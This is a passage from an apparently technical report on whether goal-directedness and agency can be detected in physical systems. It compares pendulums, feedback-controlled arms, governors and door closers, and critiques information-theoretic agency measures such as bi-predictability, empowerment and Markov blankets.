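An observer can also state the goal before seeing the behaviour, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they hypothesise a utility function and then measure how well it predicts the behaviour. This rules out contrived goals, including the test world, which nobody can build without already knowing the policy. But anyone can correctly guess in advance that a pendulum will move towards the middle, so stating the goal first doesn't rule out the goal that made the pendulum a problem.

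Success at many goals is harder to achieve by accident than success at one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that chooses actions based on its history and a goal it is given. A capable agent must come within a stated margin of the best possible success rate on every goal up to some level of complexity. The paper's main result is that capable agents contain a model of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to worlds the agent can only partly observe and to policies that involve chance.

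An ordinary pendulum fails this test because it has no way to receive a goal. If a system ignores which of two incompatible goals it has been given, such as ending up on the left or ending up on the right, its probabilities of achieving them add up to at most 1. It therefore achieves at least one of them no more than half the time.

The choice of goals still matters. The pendulum with a row of electromagnets can receive a number and settle at the corresponding place, so it does well if every goal is a resting place, but it fails if a goal is to visit one side and then stop on the other. Success on a long and varied list of goals is good evidence of a general ability to pursue goals, but many agents can't be tested this way. We can't give a woodpecker a list of goals, and a homing missile has only one.

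## Can feedback control be recognised from the motion?

The cybernetic writers distinguished a homing missile from a stone because the missile, though it may have only one goal, has a sensor and steers by the remaining error. If they were right, some experiment should distinguish a control loop from a restoring force like gravity.

### A pendulum and an arm that move alike

The hardest case is a machine that moves exactly as a pendulum does. The pair compared here is this report's own construction. One member is the standard pendulum, swinging through small angles. The other is an arm that turns in a horizontal plane on a frictionless pivot, so that gravity has no effect on its turning. Its moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) is 1, the same as the pendulum's. A sensor measures the arm's angle and angular velocity, and a motor supplies

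torque = −9.8 × angle − 1 × angular velocity.

With a moment of inertia of 1, the acceleration equals the torque, so this is the pendulum's small-angle equation. Released from the same angle, the two move identically as they swing and settle. We can't distinguish them using a record of their undisturbed motion, however long or precise. Observing their response to a gust doesn't help either, because both recover in the same way.

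Engineers build such arms on purpose. *Optimal Virtual Model Control for Robotics* (2024) describes how to program a robot's motors to act as virtual springs and dampers, sometimes with limited force to make the robot safer near people. In *Impedance Control*, a 1985 paper on robot arms, Hogan postulated that no controller could make a machine's outward behaviour distinguishable from that of a purely physical system. He compared this to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. But Hogan's physical systems can include power sources, so he was not claiming that a pendulum could imitate every robot.

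*Bounded Disturbance Amplification for Mass Chains with Passive Interconnection* (2022) explains that engineers call a mechanism passive if nobody can get more energy out of it than they have put in. A theorem about linear mechanisms shows that springs, dampers and inerters (devices that resist relative acceleration) can reproduce any standard linear law relating force to velocity that meets this condition. An unpowered mechanism can therefore imitate any linear controller that follows such a law.

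### Cutting, resetting and delaying the loop

Feedback control is easier to recognise if the experimenter can open the casing. Suppose the controller treats a missing signal as zero. With the sensor wire cut, an arm released from rest at 20 degrees stays there. If the experimenter cuts the wire as the arm first passes the middle, the arm keeps turning at 47 degrees a second. Switching off the motor has the same effect. The pendulum has no wire or power supply, and cutting its rod destroys the pendulum.

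The arm's set point is also easy to change. If the first term of the torque becomes −9.8 × (angle − r), where r is a stored number, changing r from 0 to 10 degrees makes the arm settle at 10. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, treated an adjustable constant like r as the observable evidence of an inner purpose. A person asked to keep a cursor on a mark could choose to hold it a fixed distance to one side. The experimenter would record that distance as an error, although the person was doing what they intended. Powers argued that an organism's internal processes set the constant, and that an observer can infer its value only from the state in which the organism keeps what it senses.

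Moving a resting state takes energy, as with the magnet sliding under the steel bob. Changing r by 10 degrees while the arm is at rest gives its virtual spring 0.15 joules, which the motor's supply must be able to provide. Similarly, Georgiou, Jabbari and Smith (2019) found in *Principles of lossless adjustable one-ports* that the usual laws for springs with freely variable stiffness all require a power source. The set-point test is therefore partly another test for a power supply.

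A delay disturbs the arm more distinctively. If the controller acts on slightly old readings, then as the arm swings inwards the motor responds to an angle further out than the true one and pulls inwards too hard, which cancels some of the damping. A delay of 0.05 seconds roughly halves the damping, and with anything over 0.099 seconds each swing is wider than the last. The pendulum can't have such a delay, because gravity acts on the bob at its current position.

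According to notes from Brown University, every physical feedback path involves some delay, so no real arm would match the pendulum perfectly. The mismatch is hard to see in ordinary motion. A delay of one millisecond lowers the damping by about 1 per cent, as slightly less friction would in a pendulum, and an engineer could correct for it. Shaking the arm very fast would reveal more. If the delay is 5 milliseconds and the arm is shaken more than about 50 times a second, the braking arrives so late that it adds to the motion, and the motor gives out energy. Real motors have other limits of this kind. For a robot joint that drives its load through a spring, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) derives the range of settings within which the joint can imitate a pure spring and remain passive. Too much friction in the mechanism can take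 the joint outside that range.

These experiments show that the arm has separable parts and uses power, but not that its behaviour requires either. An engineer could replace the motor with a coil spring and a damper, and the arm would move as before.

### A steady push

A constant sideways torque of 1 newton-metre, like that from a steady wind, makes both the arm and the pendulum settle 5.8 degrees off centre.

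This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find control by looking for resistance to disturbances, as researchers who follow Powers do. *Living Control Systems*, which applies his theory to honeybees, says that an experimenter can identify the variable an organism controls only by disturbing that variable. Its example is the knee jerk, in which the doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, which contracts to resist the stretch. But a spring also resists being stretched, and one 100 times as stiff as the arm's virtual spring would hold the arm within 0.06 degrees of the centre.

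*Profile-Anchored Control* (2026) notes that its fixed feedback law, which uses only the present position and velocity, does not cover constant loads such as gravity, so it adds a term that estimates the load and cancels it. The arm can likewise cancel a constant push and return exactly to the centre if its motor also uses a running total of the arm's angle over time, which grows while the arm is to the right of centre and shrinks while it is to the left. If the motor supplies an extra torque of −2 × running total, the same push first swings the arm out to about 9 degrees. As the total grows, the extra torque cancels more of the push, and after 10 seconds the arm stays within 1 degree of the centre. It eventually settles exactly at the centre, with the extra torque at −1 newton-metre.

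No unpowered mechanism can make this return if it starts at rest at the centre with as little stored energy as possible. Hogan's *Interaction Stability* gives the principle that a passive system can store any amount of energy but can give back only what it has stored. If the push moves the arm out by 5.8 degrees, it does 0.10 joules of work on the mechanism. The mechanism must do 0.10 joules of work against the push to bring the arm back, so it gains no energy from the push overall. But friction must have turned some energy into heat, or the arm would never have come to rest, and the mechanism had no source for that energy.

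This argument has two exceptions. A mechanism with a wound spring could return the arm to the centre until the spring ran down. A rusted hinge also ends up at the centre under a steady push, because it never moves. Neither weakens the test much, since an experimenter can repeat it many times to run down any spring and check that the arm moves when first pushed.

The extra term also makes the arm behave differently from a pendulum in two other experiments that need no access to its insides.

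| What the experimenter does | Pendulum | Simple arm | Arm with a running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with a steady 1 newton-metre | Rests 5.8 degrees off centre | Rests 5.8 degrees off centre | Returns to the centre |
| Moves it 20 degrees each way, once every 10 seconds | Absorbs 0.24 joules per cycle | Absorbs 0.24 joules per cycle | Gives out 0.98 joules per cycle |
| Adds a balanced wheel that raises the moment of inertia from 1 to 10 | Settles slowly | Settles slowly | Swings ever wider |

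In the slow cycle, the running total is largest as the arm passes back through the centre, so the extra torque pushes the arm in the direction it is already going. An experimenter could use the arm to drive a small machine until the arm's battery was flat. The result with the wheel follows from Hogan's example of a mass on a real spring and damper, with a motor that responds to accumulated error. That system obeys the same equation as this arm and becomes unstable when coupled to enough extra mass. Here the limit is a moment of inertia of 4.9, whereas a pendulum would settle however heavy the wheel was.

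Roboticists face the same choice with more complicated machines. *Velocity-free task-space regulator for robot manipulators with external disturbances* (2025) starts with an arm whose position feedback is passive, like the simple arm's, and adds components to handle disturbances.

An observer who can only push on a system can sometimes recognise feedback. If the system returns to exactly the same place under steady pushes of several strengths, it either uses powered feedback or measures each push directly and cancels it. A system that doesn't return may still have feedback, as the simple arm does.

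### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a general explanation for the running total. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) describes an unknown constant disturbance as a signal whose rate of change is zero. An integrator, a component that keeps a running total, can produce any such signal because its total stays constant when its input is zero. The designer therefore puts an integrator in the controller. The internal model principle generalises this. Roughly, a system that fully cancels a class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate them.

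Most versions of the principle assume that the system is already divided into a controller and the thing it controls. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, proves a version without this assumption, which makes it more useful for systems that nobody designed. He requires instead that a sudden change in the disturbance show up in the quantity being regulated. Without this condition, a system whose output is always zero, such as the rusted hinge, would be a counterexample, because it cancels every disturbance without containing a model of any.

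An internal model does not separate the arm with a running total from the pendulum, because Sontag's argument also applies to the pendulum if the regulated quantity is its angular velocity. Under a steady push, the pendulum moves to a new position and stops, so its velocity returns exactly to zero. The required integrator is the angle, which is the running total of the velocity if the pendulum starts at the centre. The restoring torque is −9.8 times that total, and it counters the effect of a constant push on the pendulum's velocity in the same way that the improved arm counters the effect on its angle.

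The same fact causes a practical problem in engineering. Scherpen (2022), in *Tuning rules for passivity-based integral control for a class of mechanical systems*, explains that if a controller accumulates only a machine's velocity, disturbances may shift the machine's resting position. This is expected because accumulated velocity is displacement, and a torque proportional to displacement acts as another spring. The principle specifies what a system must contain if it regulates a given quantity, but the observer has to choose the quantity.

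The word "model" also means less in the mathematics than it usually does. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define one system as a model of another if its states change in step with a simplified version of the other's. The arm's running total therefore counts as a model of a constant push, because neither changes once the arm has settled. They prove that an observer can interpret any such model as holding beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. However, these beliefs are very limited, because they follow the hidden situation over time but observations never alter them. They also find one of the principle's standard assumptions hard to justify.

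The arm holds no more information about the push than the pendulum does, since someone could work out the push's strength from either the arm's running total or the pendulum's angle. The arm's advantage is that it stores this information separately from the angle it is regulating, so the angle can return to zero.

### Clocks, windmills and door closers

Even a reliable test for powered feedback might detect power supplies and separable parts but not goals. In a pendulum clock, which has both, a falling weight supplies the energy, and a mechanism called an escapement passes a little of it to the pendulum on each swing. The pendulum's position triggers each push, so the loop is closed.

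The standard pendulum can serve as a clock pendulum if it has a hundredth of its usual friction and an escapement that supplies 0.27 millijoules per full swing. That exactly replaces the energy lost to friction when the pendulum swings 3 degrees to each side. If someone widens the swing to 6 degrees, friction removes four times as much energy per swing, which is more than the escapement supplies, and five minutes later the swing is down to 3.2 degrees. A swing smaller than 3 degrees grows back towards 3. Unhooking the escapement makes the swing die away, and doubling the driving weight raises the steady swing to 4.2 degrees. The clock pendulum therefore has a power source, a loop that one can cut and a steady state that one can reset, but few people would say that it is trying to swing 3 degrees.

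A defender of the cybernetic account can fairly reply that the escapement gives the same push whether the swing is too wide or too narrow. The error therefore does not govern the push, and the correction comes from friction.

This reply doesn't apply to a governor, whose response does depend on the error. A *Course Handout* on the basics of cybernetics traces the device to windmills, where millstones that turned too fast bounced and spoiled the grain. Millers adjusted the stones by hand until 1787, when Thomas Mead introduced an automatic control that used a pair of balls on hinged, spinning arms. The handout calls the pair a double conical pendulum, so the sensor in this classic feedback device was made of pendulums. One can unhitch a governor instead of cutting a wire, as Nagel imagined doing to Watt's. Like the simple arm, Watt's governor leaves a lasting error. Under a heavier load the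 engine settles at a slightly lower speed, because the valve stays further open only while the arms hang lower.

One cannot always remove a system's power without also removing what the system responds to. The handout also describes the fan-tail, a small side wheel that turned a windmill's cap to face the wind. When the wind veered, it spun the fan-tail, which turned the cap through gears. The wind was both the fan-tail's only source of energy and the thing it responded to.

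The door closer poses the opposite problem. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, describes the usual kind, which has a spring that shuts the door and a damper that stops it from banging. He calls choosing their strengths a perfect elementary example of controller design. With the right strengths, the door obeys the same equation as the pendulum and the arm. The closer has no sensor, motor or power supply, and Willems argues that treating it as something that measures an angle and sends back a force misdescribes it. The door and closer are two mechanical objects pushing on each other, with symmetrical roles. We call the closer the controller only because we know how the combination came about.

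### Signals that travel one way

Willems does think the usual picture of feedback fits some devices. In an ordinary electrical circuit, imposing a voltage produces a current, and imposing a current produces a voltage. An operational amplifier, a standard electronic component, works in only one direction, so forcing a voltage on its output does not produce the matching voltage at its input.

This suggests a better experiment than cutting a wire. The experimenter clamps the arm at the centre and feeds the controller a false reading of 10 degrees. The motor applies a torque of 1.7 newton-metres, although the arm has not moved. The experimenter then restores the true reading and twists the clamped arm with an outside torque, and the reading stays at zero. Finally, the experimenter releases the clamp and checks that the motor's torque moves the arm and that the reading follows. The results show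 that the angle affects the torque through a signal, that the torque affects the signal only by moving the arm, and that the loop is closed.

The pendulum fails immediately, because there is no signal between its angle and its torque that an experimenter could falsify. A door closer comes closer to passing, because moving the far end of its spring changes the force on a clamped door, which makes the spring's length a sort of signal. But the influence runs both ways, since pressing on the spring also changes its length. A governor is an intermediate case. Lifting its arms moves the valve and forcing the valve moves the arms, but this takes very little energy compared with the energy of the steam.

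The experiment is harder in cells. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) explains that the concentrations of one or more key molecules determine the set point. In a model of *E. coli* that Sontag analyses, the total amount of receptor changes at a rate proportional to how far receptor activity is from its usual level, so that total is the integrator. There is no wire, but a biologist would falsify the signal if they could add receptor or block its production.

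A system can pursue a goal without feedback in this strict sense, as the snake's strike at the frog illustrates. Feedback matters more for pursuits that last long enough to go wrong in unforeseen ways. Unlike a restoring force, it lets a system respond to a quantity without being physically pushed by it. For example, a missile can turn towards an engine by detecting its sound, without the pull that a pendulum bob would need to move towards something.

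Feedback is not sufficient either. The simple arm passes every step of the clamping experiment, but its controller only imitates a spring and a damper. Anyone who thinks that the arm has the goal of staying at the centre, and that the door closer does not, has to explain why the same motion is goal-directed when software produces it.

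## A double pendulum measured against trained controllers

We can't distinguish the motorised arm from the door with a closer by motion alone, but a record that also includes actions holds more information. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes to identify agents from such a record by measuring how closely states and actions are linked to what happens next. Its example of a system without agency is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the bob of another.

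### Bi-predictability and three conditions for agency

Let S be a system's state at one step, A its action and S′ the state at the next step. H stands for entropy, so H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the state is known. I stands for mutual information. Bi-predictability, P, compares the information linking the two sides of a step with the total entropy:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

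For a system with no actions, the A term drops out of P. P is then 0 if the next state is independent of what came before. P can't exceed 1/2, because two variables can't share more information than either contains.

Forward uncertainty, H(S′ | S, A), is how unsure an observer remains about the outcome after seeing the state and action. Backward uncertainty, H(S, A | S′), is how unsure the observer remains about the state and action after seeing only the outcome. The asymmetry ΔH is forward uncertainty minus backward uncertainty.

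Hafez and colleagues count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Choice: H(A | S) is above zero, so the state does not completely fix the action.
- Effect: I(A; S′ | S) is above zero, so the action helps to predict the next state even when the present state is known.
- Asymmetry: ΔH is not zero.

They regard choice and effect as what agency consists of, and asymmetry as a sign of it.

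### The pendulum and the running robot

The experiment used two batches of 300 simulated double pendulums, with random starts and equal or unequal bobs. Each pendulum's state consisted of two angles and two angular velocities, sampled 1,000 times a second. The comparison group was 21 controllers trained by reinforcement learning to run HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with a front and a back leg. Each controller received 17 readings and set 6 torques, and its policy stayed frozen during the tests.

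| System | Average P | Average ΔH (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, first batch | 0.476 | −0.0000007 |
| Double pendulum, second batch | 0.473 | −0.000001 |
| HalfCheetah controllers | 0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |

The gap looks impressive, although some of the printed pendulum figures can't be right. The second batch's minimum P, 0.4757, is higher than its mean, 0.4729. The minimum is probably the misprint, since the paper repeats the mean elsewhere. Hafez and colleagues also conclude that chaos does not lower P, using an exponent that is positive when nearby starting states move apart. The printed averages for this exponent are −6.6 and −8.6, but the largest such exponent for a frictionless pendulum should not average below zero, so these values are either on another scale or wrong.

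The only mechanical system in a companion paper, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), is the same double pendulum, with P still at about 0.48. The paper uses the pendulum as the contrasting case, but its abstract lists "classical mechanical baselines" among the systems that show the same lowering of P as the controllers.

The double pendulum is also an easy baseline. The simulated pendulum conserves energy, so it never comes to rest and has none of the plasticity or persistence that made the damped pendulum a problem.

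### What the asymmetry measures

The derivation that follows is this report's own. A conditional entropy is the entropy of everything together minus the entropy of what is already known, so

forward uncertainty = H(S, A, S′) − H(S, A)

backward uncertainty = H(S, A, S′) − H(S′)

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A).

With no action variable, ΔH is H(S′) − H(S). If the statistics are stationary, the state has the same probabilities at every step, so ΔH is zero for a woodpecker's position as well as a pendulum's. Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, prove a related result for whole histories: any stationary process is exactly as predictable backwards as forwards. They add that the two directions can require different amounts of stored information, but ΔH does not detect this asymmetry in time.

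With an action variable, H(S, A) equals H(S) + H(A | S). Under stationarity, ΔH is therefore −H(A | S), so the asymmetry condition is the same as the choice condition. The effect condition also implies the choice condition, because the information an action adds about the next state can't exceed the uncertainty about the action given the current state. The three conditions therefore reduce to one, that some part of the action not determined by the current state affects the next state.

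No deterministic controller can meet that condition if S includes everything the controller uses. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position has no choice in this sense. Neither does the motorised arm, though an engineer could give it some by adding a small random torque. (McGregor and colleagues' test of unique optimality had the opposite bias, since only deterministic policies could pass it.) Hafez and colleagues could reply that S is only the state available at the chosen level of description, so a program with hidden memory may still have choice, but whether it does would then depend partly on what the observer failed to record.

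Without stationarity, a pendulum can have a large asymmetry. Friction draws scattered copies of the standard damped pendulum together, so a fine-grained record across the copies gives a ΔH of about −1.4 bits per second, more than twice the size of the HalfCheetah figure.

### Calling the pendulum's torque an action

P falls when an observer merely relabels part of a system as an action. Suppose an observer records the state of a frictionless pendulum in a steady swing at 16 equally spaced moments in each full swing. The 16 states are equally likely, and each leads to exactly one other. So H(S), H(S′) and the information shared by S and S′ are each 4 bits, and P is 4/8, or 0.50.

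The bob passes through eight angles, once in each direction, so gravity's torque takes eight values and has an entropy of 3 bits. If the observer calls this torque an action, the shared information stays at 4 bits, because the state determines the torque. The total entropy rises to 11 bits, and P drops to 4/11, about 0.36. This relabeling doesn't change the physics, but it puts the pendulum's score closer to those of the HalfCheetah controllers than to that of the double pendulum.

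Hafez and colleagues call agents' lower P the "informational cost of agency" and attribute it to actions depending on observations. The calculation suggests instead that P is lower because adding any action variable with nonzero entropy makes the denominator of P larger. Under stationarity, P is at most H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)], which is 1/3 when actions and states have equal entropy.

This relabelled pendulum still fails the choice condition, because its state determines its torque. A coarser record of the same pendulum passes all three conditions. Suppose the pendulum swings 20 degrees each way, and eight times per full swing an observer records which side the bob is on, but not its angle. The observer also records whether the torque is to the left or right and whether it is strong or weak. The torque counts as strong when the bob is more than 14 degrees from vertical.

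1. Knowing the side leaves open whether the torque is strong or weak, each of which occurs half the time, so choice is 1 bit.
2. After a strong torque, the bob is always on the same side at the next reading. After a weak one, it has crossed half the time. The torque therefore helps to predict the next side, and effect is 0.31 bits.
3. H(S′) is 1 bit and H(S, A) is 2 bits, so ΔH is −1 bit.

Hafez and colleagues describe A as an intervention that the agent chooses, and nobody thinks a pendulum chooses its torque. But if that is why a pendulum isn't an agent, "choice" has to mean more than H(A | S) being above zero, and the formula no longer explains what choice is.

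### How the papers count

These calculations use exact probabilities, whereas Hafez and colleagues estimate entropies by sorting readings into bins and counting them within short windows. The estimates for both systems come from windows of 300 steps. (For the pendulum, the paper mentions different bins and windows for the two batches but gives only one set of values.)

Within a window, the list of next states is the list of states shifted by one step, so the two lists share all but one entry. Without an action variable, this overlap keeps the estimated ΔH within about 0.03 bits of zero for any system, even one far from stationary, so the pendulum's near-zero asymmetry results from how the states are counted.

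The double pendulum's high P is due in large part to the sampling rate. The printed averages imply that the first batch had a state entropy of about 3.6 bits, as if each pendulum spent equal times in 12 bins. At 1,000 readings a second, about 25 readings in a row would then fall in the same bin, so the next reading is usually the same as the last. A hand sweeping steadily past 12 marks in 0.3 seconds would have a P of about 0.47.

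For HalfCheetah, Hafez and colleagues sorted each reading and torque into three bins and combined them by body part. If states and next states use the same bins, the estimated ΔH is again very close to −H(A | S). A value of −0.56 then means that the binned states left about 0.56 bits of the binned torques undetermined. Some of this uncertainty may come from randomness in the policies, and some from detail lost in the bins, as with the coarse record of the pendulum. Hafez and colleagues infer choice from the use of training methods that produce random policies, and do not measure the two contributions separately.

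A short window can also produce a P of 1/3. If no state, action or next state repeated within 300 steps, each would have the same estimated entropy, log₂ 300 or 8.2 bits, and so would any combination of them. P would then be exactly 1/3, even for three lists of unrelated random numbers. At least some values must repeat in the controllers' data, because otherwise ΔH would be zero. But neither paper reports the separate entropies for HalfCheetah, so it is unclear how much of the 0.33 comes from the short window.

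The companion paper acknowledges that four bins made the entropy estimates unreliable, and leaves a systematic comparison of bins and windows for later. It argues that binning would distort the results for agents and non-agents alike under the same scheme, but the pendulum was measured with 16 bins and no action, and the robot with three bins and an action. The paper also reads the sign of ΔH backwards, taking the controllers' negative value to mean that outcomes are harder to predict than causes are to recover. A fairer comparison would calculate P for the robot without its torques.

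The companion paper also cites a P of 0.275 for conversations between language models. There, S is all the text so far, A is one model's reply and S′ is the other model's next prompt. The states and next states are different kinds of text, so ΔH no longer equals −H(A | S). It still equals H(S′) − H(S, A). A prompt of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) can have at most 5.3 bits of entropy, and a long conversation can easily have more, so we should expect a negative ΔH from the lengths alone.

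P may be more useful for detecting faults than for finding agents. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the controllers in eight ways, such as strengthening gravity or adding sensor noise. An alarm based on P, ΔH and the two uncertainties detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, compared with 44 per cent for an alarm based on reward. This evidence needs a check for false alarms, which the companion paper acknowledges is missing. The alarm sounded if any of the four measures strayed three standard deviations from normal in any later window. Even a single measure with bell-shaped variation would have about a 28 per cent chance of straying that far at least once in 120 separate windows.

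### Empowerment of a pendulum

An older measure asks how much a system could affect what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to not owning one, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a system's actions could carry to its later sensor readings:

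empowerment = max over action probabilities of I(A; later sensor reading).

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the system can bring about. An ordinary pendulum has no motor, so its only "action" is to do nothing. Its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero, as it should be for a system that is not an agent.

A pendulum with a motor has some empowerment, and the amount depends on its state. Suppose the motor of the standard pendulum can hold any torque up to half a newton-metre for one second, and a sensor then reads the angle to the nearest degree. Starting from rest at the bottom, the bob can end up anywhere in a range of about 9 degrees, which gives 3.2 bits. Starting balanced upright, where a small torque soon has a large effect, it can end up anywhere in a range of about 43 degrees, which gives 5.4 bits. *Control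 Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes the same contrast for a pendulum with a weak motor.

A controller that always seeks more empowerment will therefore often swing a pendulum up and balance it, with no reward for doing so. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), this took between 10 and 13 seconds with three versions of the measure. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) reports that a motorized double pendulum also swung upright and stayed there. The result depends on the motor's strength. Salge and colleagues found that with a strong enough motor, their pendulum stayed at the bottom, because it could already reach every position from there.

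But empowerment is weak evidence that a system is pursuing anything, because the formula doesn't depend on what the controller does. The motorised arm has the same empowerment whether its motor follows a feedback law, turns at random or never runs. Salge and colleagues propose empowerment as a possible motive for agents, and say explicitly that it measures potential influence. An ordinary pendulum scores higher on empowerment, as it does on the goal-directedness measure MEG, if a modeller treats gravity's torque as something the pendulum could have set differently.

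In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) add a measure of the information that flows in the other direction, from a system's observations to its actions, which they call "plasticity". This sense of the word is unrelated to reaching one end by several paths. They suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. This would exclude a clock hand that ignores its surroundings, because it has no plasticity, and a spectator who can change nothing and so has no empowerment.

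The difficulty is that Abel and colleagues define agents and environments symmetrically, and prove that the plasticity of each equals the empowerment of the other. Suppose someone pushes a pendulum, watches how it swings and chooses the next push accordingly. The person's influence on the pendulum is the pendulum's plasticity, and the pendulum's influence on the person is its empowerment. The person has the same two values, swapped, so judged by this exchange, either both are agents or neither is. Abel and colleagues present the criterion as speculation and leave a fuller analysis for later.

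Deterministic controllers are also a problem for the proposed criterion. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) searched for the most plastic policy in a small world with two states and two actions. The policy they found always takes one action in the first state and the other action in the second. It has about 0.92 bits of plasticity but no empowerment, because the action adds no information once the state is known. By the proposed criterion, a controller that responds perfectly to what it senses would therefore not be an agent. The same controller would have empowerment under the older definition, which assumes that it is free to act otherwise.

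### Memory, fixed rules and changing rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system's response to its inputs changes over time. They distinguish three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory, and its output is a scaled copy of its present input, perhaps with noise.
- A Class II system has an internal state, so past inputs affect its output, but the rule that combines them stays fixed.
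- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of its earlier outputs.

They hold that every agent must be in Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent.

The paper does not discuss pendulums, but a standard pendulum fits Class II if we treat pushes as its inputs and angles as its outputs. Its angle and velocity preserve traces of earlier pushes, but its law of motion stays the same, so it isn't an agent. The paper's example of Class II is a basic memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. The classification of thermostats is less clear, since the paper lists the simple on/off kind under both Class I and Class II.

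One of their tests plots a system's output against a rhythmic input. A memoryless system traces a line, a system with memory traces a loop, and an adapting system traces a loop that drifts. A pendulum pushed in a steady rhythm would keep tracing the same loop, which correctly places it in Class II. Another test speeds up the rhythm and tracks how strongly the output follows the input. They interpret a rise in this gain as adaptation when it occurs in a modified memristor. But with no change in its rule, the standard pendulum's gain would rise from about 6 to 11 degrees per newton-metre as the pushes neared its natural rhythm. The gain would then turn negative as the bob began to move against the pushes.

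A deeper problem is that a change of rule can be hard to tell from a change of state, as with the frozen controller with a memory. The modified memristor counts as Class III because two slowly changing quantities adjust its sensitivity, but someone who included those quantities in the state would describe the whole device as Class II. Kagan and colleagues object to making agency relative to a frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. But their hierarchy also seems to need a frame, at least for deciding which quantities belong to the rule.

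Some pendulums might reach Class III. If swinging warms the grease in a pivot, the grease thins and friction falls, so the pendulum's past motion changes how it responds to the next push. This example shows that the condition requires very little, though it does not refute the condition, which is only meant to be necessary.

The condition also excludes the HalfCheetah controllers, which Hafez and colleagues count as agents. The controllers' policies were frozen, so they were in Class II at most. The causal definition would exclude them for the same reason.

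## What is assumed when statistics, boundaries and policies are held fixed

Most formal tests of agency assume that the probabilities describing a system, the boundary between the system and its surroundings, or the system's policy will stay the same. Writers often call all three assumptions "stationarity", but a system can meet one and break another. Freezing the policies of the HalfCheetah controllers made them easier to measure, because the same rule produced every reading, but some definitions do not count the frozen controllers as agents.

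An observer with a single record has to assume that probabilities stay constant to pool readings from different times. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right at random for 100 trials, learns where the cheese is, and goes right 95 per cent of the time for the next 100. In the pooled record it goes right 72.5 per cent of the time, which was not its rate in either half. The pooled choices have 0.85 bits of entropy, while the two halves average 0.64. Pooling can also make unrelated things appear to share information. If a pendulum settles while a cup of tea cools beside it, wide swings coincide with hot tea and narrow swings with cool tea.

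The boundary specifies which variables are inside the system, and measures of information can't be calculated without that list. The list is usually held fixed, but an animal keeps replacing its atoms as it eats and breathes, and it gains more as it grows.

A score such as MEG combines many decisions, so it describes a single policy only if the system followed one throughout. This assumption fails if the system learns, and the causal definition of agency requires a policy that can change. Whether a policy is fixed can also depend on the timescale. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how *E. coli* suppress their respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. A single cell may follow that rule all its life, but evolution can weaken it over generations if warmth stops predicting a loss of oxygen.

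In the table, the "policy" of a pendulum or flame is its law of motion.

| System | Probabilities | Boundary | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless pendulum | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Damped pendulum after a release | Change until it settles | Constant | Constant |
| Steadily burning candle flame | Constant | Changes, if the flame is a set of molecules | Constant |
| Program that keeps relearning odds that shift at random | Constant in the long run | Constant | Changes |
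| Growing child | Change | Changes | Changes |

The frictionless pendulum's probabilities are constant if the observer samples whole swings or doesn't know where in its swing the pendulum started. This makes it an ideal subject for these tests, while the child, the clearest agent in the table, meets none of the assumptions.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a boundary defined by statistics alone. It is a set of variables, and the inside of the system is statistically independent of the outside given their values. An observer who knows those values learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside.

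The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for networks of variables. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain them with a version of his burglar alarm example. The alarm responds to movement, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat might cause. Power surges also set it off, and two neighbours may telephone if they hear it. The blanket of the movement contains its possible causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the power surge). The surge is included because, once the alarm has rung, finding out that there was no surge makes movement more likely. The telephone calls are left out because they give no further information about movement once the observer knows whether the alarm rang.

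The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies Markov blankets to physical systems. It divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside affects directly and the inside does not, and active states, which the inside affects directly and the outside does not. The usual example is a cell and its membrane, but the principle is very broad. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, people have argued that swinging pendulums, Watt governors and pebbles all minimise free energy.

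### How a steady state comes to look like inference

The principle also assumes that the system reaches a steady state. Random disturbances still move it from state to state, but the probability of finding it in any given state no longer changes. The "surprise" of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rare states have high surprise.

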